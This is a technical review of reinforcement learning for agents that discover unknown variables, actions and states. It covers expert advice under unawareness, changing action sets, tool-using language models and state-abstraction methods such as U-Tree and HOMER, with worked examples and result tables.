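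The central axiom is that a person's ranking of lotteries over outcomes does not depend on which acts they are aware of. The rule fixes the ratios among the probabilities of the old possibilities, but not the total probability of the new ones, so the designer has to choose ρ.

There are also cases where the ratios should change. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), a paper on this problem, notes that becoming aware of something is often informative in itself. The conversation about the umbrella is an example. The expert mentions rain when the robot asks why the advice changed, which is good evidence that rain affects something important. But with ρ at 0.1, the robot gives rain only a 10% chance of influencing any particular variable under any particular action.

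*Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), a companion paper on one-step decisions, uses some of this evidence. Its agent assumes that anything the expert mentions affects the reward, directly or through other variables, so it rejects any model in which a variable outside the reward function influences nothing.

### Coffee-Robot and Factory

The larger test problem, Factory, involves shaping, painting and connecting two widgets. The reward is higher if the product's quality matches the demand, so an agent may need to bolt the widgets together for one order and glue them for another. The agent's initial model includes only whether the widgets are connected and the actions of bolting, gluing and drilling, so it represents the task as just connecting them.

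| | Coffee-Robot | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| State variables (known at the start) | 6 (1) | 14 (1) |
| Actions (known at the start) | 4 (1) | 14 (4) |
| State-action pairs | 256 | 774,144 |
| Steps per run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs | 50 | 20 |

The Factory problem has 55,296 states and 14 actions, which makes 774,144 state-action pairs. The agent can try at most 1.3% of these pairs in 10,000 steps, so it has to generalise to the rest. Innes and Lascarides describe the problem as having around a million states, but that figure is closer to the number of state-action pairs.

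The agent learned the best policy in both problems. A second version, which reset its transition model and value function after each discovery, also learned it but took longer. Keeping the old model and value function therefore sped up learning, even though the agent had formed them without knowing about important variables.

The upper benchmark was an agent that had the best policy from the start. The experiments did not include an agent that knew every variable and action but still had to learn what the actions did, so they do not show how much of the delay came from unawareness and how much from ordinary learning.

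Innes and Lascarides also varied the expert's tolerance β, using 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. With the most tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could get an umbrella, because once it could buy and deliver coffee, its remaining loss was too small for the expert to interrupt. This hardly mattered, since the umbrella would have added little reward. In Factory, where there was much more to discover, the agent with the most tolerant expert earned substantially less reward.

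If the parcel robot knows only the safe route, it loses 1.9 per delivery compared with taking the lift. An expert with a tolerance of 1 would eventually mention the lift, but one with a tolerance of 2 never would.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss per episode eventually stays within the expert's tolerance, however little information the agent starts with. The proof assumes that the best policy always brings an episode to an end. It also assumes that every variable matters to the choice of action, meaning that for each variable there are two states that differ only in that variable and have different best actions. Without this second assumption, a variable might never cause a conflict in the advice, and the agent might never have reason to ask about it.

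The standard versions of both test problems failed the first condition, so Innes and Lascarides changed them. They lowered the discount factor in Coffee-Robot from 0.9 to 0.8, and in Factory they added a reward of 0.01 to final states that had previously given no reward.

Unlike the result for URMAX, the theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. The tolerance also has to cover the loss from exploration. In the experiments, the agent chose a random action a tenth of the time, and if it does this forever, its loss can never fall to zero.

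The expert takes the place of the discovery probability. As long as the best policy needs an action the agent doesn't know and the agent's loss stays above β, the expert will eventually reveal a missing action. Once the loss is below β, the expert stops offering advice, so the agent has no chance of learning a new action this way. An expert with a lower β can bring the agent closer to the best policy, but has to interrupt more often.

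### An expert who is never wrong

The main objection to this model is that the expert could simply give the agent the best policy. To judge whether the agent's loss exceeds β and whether another action was better, the expert needs to know the complete MDP and the value of every action under that policy.

Innes and Lascarides reply that people often can't explain a whole task at once but can correct particular mistakes, as when a pharmacologist objects to a prescription. This is a good reason to use short, specific messages. But the model assumes that the expert is never mistaken, even though a pharmacologist can be.

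A mistake by the expert could do lasting damage. The agent follows the bold form of the advice whatever its own data suggest, so one bad recommendation determines what it does in every situation that looks the same. If the expert later corrects the mistake, the agent sees a conflict and asks which variable was different. It cannot consider that the expert was wrong the first time, so at best it adds an irrelevant variable to its model. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

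Advice that sounds harmless can hurt an agent's performance. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned a simple version of the video game Kangaroo almost perfectly by itself, but did much worse when the researchers gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". Advice worked better in a block-stacking task, where the agent asked for it in situations it found difficult.

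Other researchers have let the agent doubt its adviser. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) has people state how uncertain they are about their advice, which makes some actions more or less likely without dictating the choice. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) have the agent infer the adviser's reliability over time and give it an "ask" action that carries a penalty. Neither method is designed to discover variables, but an agent that combined either one with variable discovery could attribute the conflict over the umbrella to a missing variable or to an unreliable adviser.

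In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider environments where some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that tries everything, as R-MAX does, may be stuck with low reward after its first choice. Their agent asks a mentor, who need not be optimal, what to do whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation, and reuses the answers in similar ones. They prove that the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both fall to zero.

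If the mentor is mediocre, this guarantees only mediocre performance. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kosoy in which the agent can do better than its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses.

The newer guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. The bound on the average loss shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in the description of a state. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 2²², or about 4 million, times as many steps. The agent must also be given the list of actions from the start, so this mentor can recommend the lift only to a robot whose list already includes using it.

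### Teaching a robot a new word

Innes and Lascarides assume that an agent can observe a variable as soon as it hears the variable's name. Lascarides and other colleagues later dropped this assumption in *SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024). A person asks a robot to put the two Granny Smith apples in a basket, but the robot can't tell Granny Smiths from other apples. It adds the term to its vocabulary and then has to learn which objects the term applies to.

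The robot can ask the person to point to examples, or attempt the task and risk a correction. The reward is 1 for success and -1 for failure. A question carries a larger penalty when the person has to point to more objects or work out a longer description. The robot learns how to weigh the information it expects from a question against the reward it expects from acting.

It also draws logical conclusions from the answers. If the person points to "the two Granny Smiths", the robot infers that none of the other apples is one. Rubavicius and colleagues tested the value of these inferences with a real robot arm and four arrangements of apples, presented in all 24 possible orders:

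| Robot | Total reward over four tasks | Recognition score (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions and draws inferences | 0.47 | 51.6 |
| Asks questions without drawing inferences | −3.45 | 45.1 |
| Learns only from corrections | −3.70 | 50.5 |

The first robot earned much more reward than the third, but it was hardly better at recognising the apples, and the margins of error overlap. Its advantage came mainly from asking a more useful question. It usually began by asking the person to point out both Granny Smiths, which amounts to asking for the solution. The penalty for asking was as large as the reward for completing the task, so the robot gained nothing overall until it was confident enough to choose the apples itself. The method depends on a cooperative user, and Rubavicius and colleagues acknowledge that real users may try to deceive a robot.

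### Language models as advisers

A language model could replace the expert and would always be available, but it can be wrong. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. They trained an agent in the usual way and let it consult a language model whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. On new maps of the same size as the training maps, the advice did not reliably help.

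On smaller maps, the agent alone almost never reached the goal. With advice from models of 32 or 72 billion parameters, it succeeded 95% of the time on a 4×4 grid. On a 7×7 grid, it succeeded 58% of the time with the 32-billion-parameter model and 68% with the 72-billion-parameter model. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters barely helped. The agent was uncertain at every step on these smaller maps and always asked, so its successes are not evidence for asking selectively. The language model overruled the agent about half the time.

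*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) tests how often an agent should ask for advice while it is still learning. Before each question, the agent predicts the possible answers, and it asks only if it expects the advice to help enough to justify the question. In a task where the agent had to find an object in a grid world, asking at every step, about 3,400 times over 60 episodes, led to worse results than never asking. The selective agent asked about 80 questions and improved its average return by 0.03, but it gained nothing in a second task.

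The number of questions seems to have mattered more than their timing. An agent that asked the same number of questions early in each episode did about as well as the selective one. Shihab and colleagues used models with only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model might be worth consulting more often.

In both experiments, the prompt limited the language model's choices to actions the agent already had. The model could recommend a better action from that list, but not one the agent didn't know about, such as using an umbrella.

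## Reusing a policy when new actions are added

Once an agent knows about a new action, through a search or an expert's advice, it still has to learn when to use it. In many applications the agent doesn't have to discover new actions. Its list of actions grows when a website uploads new tutorials, a drug comes on the market or an engineer gives a robot another motor. If the agent started learning again from scratch each time, it would lose everything it had learned with the shorter list.

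In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) keep most of the old policy by splitting it in two. One part outputs a useful change in the state, and the other maps it to an available action that causes roughly that change.

### Why one output per action breaks

A neural network policy usually has one output for each action. The network condenses the state into, say, 64 numbers, and each action has its own row of 64 weights. Multiplying the row by the 64 numbers gives the action's score, and the policy is more likely to choose actions with higher scores.

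With 300 actions, there are 300 rows. If 300 more actions are added, the network has no rows for them. The designer can add rows with random weights, but then the new actions' scores are random too, and the agent will use those actions at the wrong times. It has to learn from rewards when each new action is useful, even if the action does almost the same thing as one it has used for years. The agent could ignore the new actions, but then it could never benefit from them.

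### A space of effects

In the split policy, the first part takes the state and outputs a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. The second part, the mapping, turns that point into probabilities for the available actions. Only the mapping depends on how many actions there are.

This helps only if actions with similar effects lie close together in the space. The agent learns such a space with the help of an inverse dynamics model, which looks at two successive states and estimates what caused the change. Training works as follows:

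1. The agent takes a random action a in state s and records the next state, s′.
2. The inverse model receives s and s′ and outputs a point e.
3. The mapping receives e and gives a probability for each action.
4. Training adjusts the inverse model and the mapping to make the probability of a higher.

The mapping sees only the point, so the point has to carry the information about what changed. The training objective is to maximise the average of

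log P(a | e) − λ × (distance of the inverse model's output from a standard normal distribution)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets its weight. Rewards play no part in this, so the agent can learn the mapping from far fewer samples than it needs to learn a policy.

When new actions arrive, the agent adds a row to the mapping for each one, acts at random for a while, and retrains the mapping and the inverse model on what it observes. The first part of the policy stays the same during this phase. The agent then freezes the mapping and resumes improving the first part from rewards.

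### A diagonal step and a lift

Suppose the parcel robot can move one metre east or one metre north, and its learned space has one dimension for each direction. The door is to the north-east, so both moves are equally useful, and the first part of the policy outputs the point (0.7, 0.7). The row for moving east is (4, 0) and the row for moving north is (0, 4), so each action has a score of 2.8 and the robot chooses each with probability 0.5.

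An engineer now adds a diagonal step, which moves the robot 0.7 metres in both directions. The inverse model already represents movements east and north, so it places the new step near (0.7, 0.7). Suppose retraining gives the step a row of (2.8, 2.8). The step's score is then 3.92, and the robot chooses it about 60% of the time. The robot uses the new action in a suitable place before receiving any reward for doing so.

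The lift is different because no old action changed the floor, so the inverse model has not learned to represent such a change and the policy has not learned to output a point for one. If the lift's row starts at zero, its score is zero in every state, and the robot takes the lift about 1% of the time near the door, whether or not the parcel has to go upstairs. Retraining may give floor changes a separate region, but the policy must still learn from rewards to output points there. Retraining may also place the lift close to an old action such as moving north, and then the robot will sometimes go up when it should go north.

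Chandak and colleagues do not expect their method to work well when new actions are unrelated to the old ones. They give new product categories and tutorials on new topics as examples.

### How much an incomplete list can cost

Chandak and colleagues compare the best policy for the available actions with the best policy for all possible actions, including those that have not arrived yet. They prove that the difference in value is at most

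γρε Rmax / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The constant ρ limits how quickly effects change across the space, so that the next-state probabilities of two actions a distance d apart differ by at most ρd in total. The reward must depend only on the state and lie between −Rmax and Rmax. If new actions keep arriving from every part of the space, ε shrinks to zero and so does the loss. An imperfect mapping adds a second error term to ρε.

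The paper defines ε slightly differently, using only distances between available actions, but the proof works only with the definition given here. Under the paper's definition, a robot with two almost identical ways of walking would have a tiny ε, and the theorem would imply that being able to take a lift could hardly help it.

The bound is also loose. The values of two policies can differ by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ρε is below 2(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.9 this is about 0.22, so any missing action must have an available substitute that leads to the same next state at least 89% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the value in the maze experiment below, the figure is 99%. The maze cannot meet this requirement because its states are exact coordinates, and two slightly different moves almost always end at different coordinates. The theorem explains why similar actions can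 stand in for each other, but it does not predict the experimental results.

### The maze and the recommender systems

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In each, they divided the actions at random into five equal batches and released one batch at a time. The approximate number of available actions was:

| | Start | After 1st change | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
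| Maze | 51 | 102 | 154 | 205 | 256 |
| Video tutorials | 300 | 599 | 899 | 1,198 | 1,498 |
| Editing tools | 369 | 737 | 1,106 | 1,474 | 1,843 |

In the maze, the agent has eight thrusters pointing in different directions and can turn each one on or off, which gives 2⁸ = 256 actions. In the other two problems, the agent recommends the next tutorial to watch or the next tool to use in a media editor. The users are simulated from logs of 29 million clicks on tutorials and 1.75 billion uses of editing tools.

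One baseline restarted learning after every change, while the other kept its old policy and added new outputs. The better of two versions of the split policy performed "almost twice as well" as both baselines on all three problems. The baseline with added outputs kept what it had learned but made poor use of the new actions, and in the maze it sometimes failed altogether.

Not all of this advantage comes from reusing the policy. The split policy was already ahead before the first new batch arrived, because a space of effects also helps an agent learn with a fixed list of actions. The random batches also made the test easier, since each new batch resembled the old ones. If the eight thrusters are equally strong, the maze's 256 actions produce only 81 different movements, so many of the new actions had exactly the same effects as old ones.

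The retraining phase could be a problem outside a simulation. After each change, the recommender systems needed 2,000 sequences of random recommendations. That might be acceptable on a tutorial website, but a hospital could not prescribe drugs at random to learn their effects.

Actions can also disappear, as when a regulator bans a drug. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to this case. The agent also learns a space of effects from pairs of states, and it blocks the outputs of unavailable actions. It limits changes to the weights that mattered for earlier sets of actions, so it can still act well if one returns. It outperformed other continual-learning methods in three environments, but Pan and colleagues assume that an action has the same effects in every set that includes it.

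### Learning from examples or from recent experience

An agent could avoid retraining if it received examples of what each new action does. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in CREATE, a set of physics puzzles with 2,111 tools such as cannons, fans and trampolines. The agent places tools to guide a ball to a target. For every tool, the agent first receives recordings of a test ball hitting it from various directions, and a neural network condenses them into a description of the tool. The policy then scores each description against the current state, so it can score tools it has never used.

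A policy trained from scratch with the new tools needed about 3 million steps to perform as well as this agent did immediately. The agent also did better than a version similar to Chandak and colleagues' design, in which the policy output a point and took the nearest action. Jain and colleagues suggest that two tools can be close together in the space without being equally useful for the task. The agent's performance fell gradually as the new tools became less like the old ones, though it still solved some puzzles with types of tool it had never used in training.

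The original method used 45 recordings per tool, which someone has to make. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo, 2025) reduced this to between five and nine. With five recordings per tool, its agent got the ball to the target in 23% of attempts at one puzzle, compared with 3% for Jain and colleagues' encoder. In a harder puzzle, the agent never succeeded with five recordings per tool and succeeded in 8% of attempts with nine.

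Other agents find out what an action does by trying it, without changing their weights. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced the method they build on. It trains a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next action in the complete learning histories of other agents. Because the agents in those histories keep improving, the model learns to improve as well. But it has one output per action, so it can't use actions added after training.

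Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, removed those outputs. Their model represents each action by a random vector. Because the vectors change at every training step, the model can't memorise what they mean and has to infer it from what happened after each action earlier in the sequence. To act, it outputs a vector and selects an action with a similar one.

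Sinii and colleagues trained the model on 50 actions in a grid world where it had to find a hidden goal. It succeeded 87% of the time on average across several sets of actions, including one with 75 new actions and one with all 125. However, every action was a sequence of three basic moves, so the new actions only rearranged moves the model had seen. They warn that the model may need time to understand a very different action and could do harm while trying it. The length of the vectors also limits how many actions the model can reliably tell apart.

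More recent work in this line addresses larger and more varied problems. *Vintix II* (2026) trains one sequence model on many domains of continuous-control tasks, such as those in robotics. The model performs substantially better on unseen tasks than earlier models of this kind.

### Language models with new tools

By 2026, the most common agents with changing lists of actions were language models that call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes such an agent's task as a partially observable MDP in which every action is either a text reply or a tool call. The model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs as text, so it does not need a new output for each tool. To add a tool, the designer only has to describe it in the prompt.

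This could help with an action like the lift. The description may include the fact that it goes to another floor, and the model was trained on text about floors and lifts, even if none of its earlier tools did anything similar. But the model has to use the description. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), using unfamiliar tools depends on understanding their documentation rather than repeating memorised patterns of calls.

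Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested whether models do this. They trained two copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about places with 12 tools. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct answers. They then changed the tools:

| Change | Imitation, % correct | Reinforcement learning, % correct |
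|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Synonyms in the name of the map tool | 75.5 | 91.7 |
| Synonyms in the name of the price tool | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| A "1" inserted in the name of the price tool | 66.9 | 90.9 |

None of these changes affected what the tools did, but a single extra character lowered the imitation-trained model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Its accuracy fell by 50 points when a familiar tool stayed in the list with a description that said not to use it for its old purpose, and a new tool did that job instead. The model trained by reinforcement learning was less affected, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the penalties it received in training for calling the wrong tool.

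In another test, which resembles the diagonal step, Lv and colleagues added tools that each did the work of two old ones, such as finding a telephone number directly from a name instead of looking up the coordinates first. The model trained by reinforcement learning used these shortcuts. When the tools had to run in the opposite order from training, both models did much worse, even though the documentation stated the new order.

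Lv and colleagues removed much of the imitation-trained model's weakness by replacing 30% of its training examples with ones that contained altered names, unexpected errors or instructions to switch tools. The 50-point loss fell to 4 points, and the loss from reversing the order fell from 28 points to 10. They used a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how often the best models of 2026 make these mistakes.

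A language model can also write its own tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write and call reusable tools. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out reasoning problems, the highest of the methods compared. Its tools also worked for a much smaller model that was not part of the training. The tools were new actions for the smaller model, but shortcuts for things the model that wrote them could already do in code.

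## Learning which observations count as different states

An agent can know every useful action and still choose badly if it can't distinguish the situations that require different actions. A robot with a camera observes far more than it needs, so it must learn, or be told, which differences matter. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible forms, and R-MAX would treat each one as a separate state to explore.

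An agent can reduce the number of states by grouping observations itself. It can treat two observations as the same state if they predict the same reward, or if the same actions lead to them and the same outcomes follow. The choice between these rules matters most when the reward might change.

### Splitting states by reward

*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) describes U-Tree, an algorithm that starts with a single state and splits it only where a distinction helps to predict reward. The agent records the action, observation and reward at every step. A decision tree sorts these records into groups, and each group is a state with its own value for each action.

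Below each state, the agent keeps trial branches that divide its records by one more feature. It compares the future discounted rewards on the two sides with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. If the difference is statistically significant, the agent makes the trial branch permanent and starts testing new ones below it.

Suppose the parcel robot has a camera but doesn't know that wet tiles are a problem. It has crossed the tile 20 times, with a return of either 9 or 4 each time:

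| | Returns of 9 | Returns of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor looked shiny | 2 | 8 |
| Floor looked dull | 9 | 1 |
| Parcel was red | 5 | 5 |
| Parcel was blue | 6 | 4 |

The test measures the largest gap between the two samples in the share of returns at or below some value. The gap for the floor's appearance is 0.7, because 80% of the shiny crossings returned 4 but only 10% of the dull ones did. If appearance made no difference, a gap this large would occur at most 1.2% of the time, so the robot splits the state. The gap for the parcel's colour is 0.1, so the robot ignores the colour.

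Before the split, crossing the tile had an average return of 6.75, so the robot should have taken the safe route, worth 8.1. After the split, it can cross when the floor is dull, for an average of 8.5. However, an agent that tested a hundred irrelevant features at this significance level would make about one needless split on average.

The tree can also branch on what the agent observed or did several steps earlier. If the robot can see the shine only from the corridor, it can still use that observation when it reaches the tile. Because some features matter only in combination, the agent can test branches several levels deep before it adopts any of them.

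McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway with slower and faster trucks. The agent could look in four directions or move into the lane it was looking at. It lost 10 points for scraping a truck and 1 point while a truck behind was honking, and otherwise gained 0.1 for making progress. The simulation had over 21,000 states, and the sensors could return over 2,500 different readings. The agent sometimes had to remember the last three readings, so a plain table would have to cover about 16 billion combinations. U-Tree needed only 143 states, and it drove better than a policy an expert had written by hand in only two hours.

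### Many observations of a few hidden states

Later researchers proved how much experience an agent needs to learn its own states in a block MDP, a model in which a small number of hidden states generate a large, possibly infinite, number of observations. A robot in an office might never take the same photograph twice, but every photograph shows one of a few rooms. The model requires that no two states can produce the same observation, so one photograph is always enough to identify the room. This makes block MDPs much easier than general partially observable MDPs.

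The agent doesn't know which photographs show the same room. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the agent could learn a good decoder, a function from observations to hidden states, it would have an ordinary MDP with few states, and guarantees like R-MAX's would apply. But the agent needs to visit the rooms to learn the decoder, and without a decoder it can't tell which rooms it hasn't visited.

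Compressing the images does not solve the problem of learning which ones count as different states. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each observation is a string of bits. The first bit identifies the state and the rest are random. If a program has to compress the string to one bit and then reconstruct as much of it as possible, it does just as well by keeping one of the random bits as by keeping the first.

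HOMER, an algorithm by Misra and colleagues, groups observations by their dynamics. It treats two observations as the same state if they are kinematically inseparable, which means they meet two conditions. First, every action must lead from both to the same next observations with the same probabilities. Second, knowing which of the two the agent reached must not help in inferring where it was before or what it did there.

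HOMER learns the groups for one time step after another, as follows:

1. The agent follows one of the exploration policies it has already learned, takes a random action, and records the observations before and after it.
2. It makes fake records by replacing the second observation with one from another record.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the real records from the fake ones. The classifier can't use the second observation directly, but must first reduce it to one of N labels.
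4. For each label, the agent trains a policy to reach observations with that label, and adds it to the exploration policies.

The labels come to match the hidden states because of what the classifier has to predict. For a perfect classifier, the probability that a record is real is

P(x′ | x, a) / [P(x′ | x, a) + ρ(x′)]

where x and x′ are the two observations and ρ(x′) is how often x′ appears in all the records for that step. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left towards an office or right towards an archive, but a faulty wheel sends it to the wrong room a fifth of the time. If it turns each way equally often, it reaches each room half the time. A photograph of the office after a left turn has a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. After a right turn, the score is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29.

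These scores are the same for every photograph of the office, because a photograph's rarity reduces P(x′ | x, a) and ρ(x′) by the same factor, which cancels. For photographs of the archive, the two scores are reversed. The classifier can therefore use one label per room without losing accuracy, but it would make more mistakes if it gave both rooms the same label.

### HOMER's guarantee and the combination lock

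Misra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, HOMER finds a set of policies that includes, for each hidden state, one that reaches it at least half as often as the best possible policy would. With these policies, the agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. The number of episodes required is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the episode length, and does not depend on the number of possible observations.

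The proof has several conditions besides the one that each observation comes from a single state. The agent needs an upper limit on the number of states and a lower limit on how easy the hardest state is to reach. Its policies and classifiers must be flexible enough to represent the right answers, and it must be able to train them efficiently. This last condition is substantial. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) cites later proofs that learning in a block MDP is strictly harder than the matching supervised problem of predicting something from a single observation. HOMER assumes an efficient solution to a different problem, where each example has two observations.

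To test HOMER, Misra and colleagues designed a task they call a diabolical combination lock, which has 100 steps with ten possible actions at each. At every step the agent is in one of two good states or a bad one. Each good state has one correct action, which leads at random to one of the next two good states. Any other action leads to the bad states for the rest of the episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 for getting all 100 steps right. It also has an even chance of earning 0.1 when it first makes a mistake, which encourages it to fail. Random actions succeed with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Memorising a sequence doesn't help much, because the correct action depends on which good state the agent is in, and noise in the observations obscures that state.

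| Method | Longest lock solved, in steps |
|---|---|
| Two standard algorithms (A2C and PPO) | 3 |
| The same two with a bonus for novel observations | 25 |
| HOMER | 100 |

The algorithm from *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019), an earlier method for block MDPs, failed to solve the lock at any length. Its guarantee relies on extra assumptions that the lock violates, and in practice it could not distinguish the two good states. HOMER recovered the hidden states almost perfectly, wrongly merging two of them only once in 100 steps. It also merged the good states wherever they had the same correct action, as it should, because nothing then distinguishes them.

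HOMER solved the lock within 10 million episodes, far fewer than the proof allows for. The first term of the bound is about 52 billion, even if we count only the three states at each step and leave out constants and logarithms. But the lock is an artificial problem with simple observations, 128 numbers that encode the state in a fixed linear way, so this result does not show how HOMER would do with real photographs.

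### When the reward changes

Suppose the robot at the junction earns 10 for handing over a parcel in either room. Because the rewards are the same, U-Tree treats the two rooms as one state. Then the archive closes, and a delivery there earns nothing. A robot with separate states for the rooms can turn left and earn 8 on average, ignoring discounting. A robot with a single state for both estimates that a delivery now earns about 5 whichever way it turns.

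U-Tree could eventually recover, because it keeps its raw records and would find the difference after enough deliveries under the new reward. Until then, telling the robot that the archive had closed would not help, because none of its states refers to the archive. A learner that had kept only the merged state and discarded the photographs would have to start learning again.

HOMER distinguishes the rooms from the start, because a left turn usually leads to one and a right turn to the other. It would merge them if the robot reached each room with the same odds whatever it did and both had the same exits. Merging them would be safe in HOMER because its final policies use the photographs rather than the labels. The labels only guide exploration, and any policy that is best at reaching one of two inseparable observations is also best at reaching the other. An agent that planned with the labels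 alone could not tell the merged rooms apart.

Grouping by dynamics has the disadvantage of making the agent keep distinctions that may never matter. If the building has ten lamps that each stay on or off for the whole episode, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many states to learn, even if no reward ever depends on a lamp. (Lamps that flickered at random would count as noise.) U-Tree would ignore the fixed lamps, but HOMER's bound grows with the eighth power of the number of states, so the lamps multiply its first term by about 10²⁴.

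A standard compromise is bisimulation, which merges states that have the same rewards and the same transitions between groups. Misra and colleagues point out that this definition needs the reward. If only the transitions had to match, an agent could put every observation into a single group, since every action would lead from that group back to itself. However, including the reward can make the number of samples needed to learn the groups grow exponentially with the length of the task.

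How much detail an agent should keep therefore depends on how sure it is of the reward. If the reward is certain and permanent, the robot can safely merge the office and the archive. If there is a 10% chance that one of them will stop giving a reward, keeping them separate is worth an average of 0.3 per delivery, because the robot would lose 3 in that case if it had merged them. An agent considering several possible reward functions can safely merge two states with the same dynamics only if they have the same rewards under every one of those functions.

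### State features learned without a reward

Recent methods for neural networks prepare for many rewards at once. The agent learns from recorded behaviour without any rewards, and only later receives a reward function, for which it must produce a good policy immediately. *TD-JEPA* (2025) does this by learning a list of numerical features ψ(s) for each state, along with a prediction of the features that will follow each action. It learns the predictions in much the same way as Q-learning learns values, with the features in place of the reward:

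F(s, a) = average of [ψ(s′) + γF(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Suppose a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights z. The value of an action is then the sum of its predicted features F(s, a) with the same weights. The agent finds the weights that fit the new reward best and uses the policy it has learned for them, without further training.

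Suppose the robot has two features, one for being in the office and one for being in the archive, and the episode ends when it reaches either room. The predictions are (0.8, 0.2) for turning left and (0.2, 0.8) for turning right. When both rooms give a reward of 10, the weights are (10, 10) and both turns are worth 10. When the archive closes, the weights become (10, 0). Turning left is then worth 8 and turning right is worth 2, so the robot can immediately choose left.

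If the robot had learned only one feature, for being in either room, the best fit to the new reward would be a weight of 5, and both turns would be worth 5. The method works only for rewards that the features can express, so a distinction that the features leave out is unavailable in every later task. The transition probabilities must also stay the same, because the predictions depend on them.

Learning without a reward brings back the problem seen with bisimulation, that the agent could give every state the same features. It could then predict them perfectly, but they would be useless. *ABI* (2026), which builds on TD-JEPA, adds penalties that keep the features varied and independent of one another. It also predicts the features that follow a sequence of actions, assuming that the agent then behaves as in the recorded data. This means it doesn't need to learn a policy while it learns without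 a reward.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) argues that learning predictions from other predictions, as in the equation above, is a known source of difficulties. Its simpler alternative trains the features to predict only the states that follow a given sequence of actions. Other methods train the agent on a set of invented rewards, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls "pseudo reward-free" training to distinguish it from reward-free training. With invented rewards, the designer again influences which distinctions the agent learns. If every invented reward has the same value in the office and the archive, the agent has no reason to separate them.

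### An unlimited number of hidden states

One observation is enough to identify the state in a block MDP, but not in a corridor where every section looks the same. The agent also may not know how many sections the corridor has. In *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Doshi-Velez, 2009), the agent assumes that there are infinitely many hidden states, of which it has visited only a few.

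The model assigns each state a popularity by repeatedly breaking a stick. The first state gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on. With one common setting, the average shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the agent will probably spend most of its time in a few states, but a new one is always possible. The agent needs to represent only the states it seems to have visited, plus one that stands for all the rest. It samples several models that could explain what it has observed so far, and chooses actions by looking a few steps ahead in them.

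In one experiment, the agent walked along a corridor of six sections in which only the two ends looked different. At first it used one state for the whole middle. Later it inferred from the number of steps it took to reach the end that there were six states. When parts of the corridor split into identical upper and lower branches, it never gave the branches separate states.

Doshi-Velez also tried the model on standard problems. The last column of the table gives the reward of a similar agent that knew the true number of states:

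| Problem | True states | States inferred | Reward | Reward if told the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2.1 | 4.06 | 0.49 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Network | 7 | 4.36 | 6,508 | 7,267 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 7.36 | −13 | −51 |
| Dialogue | 51 | 2 | −1,009 | −1,326 |

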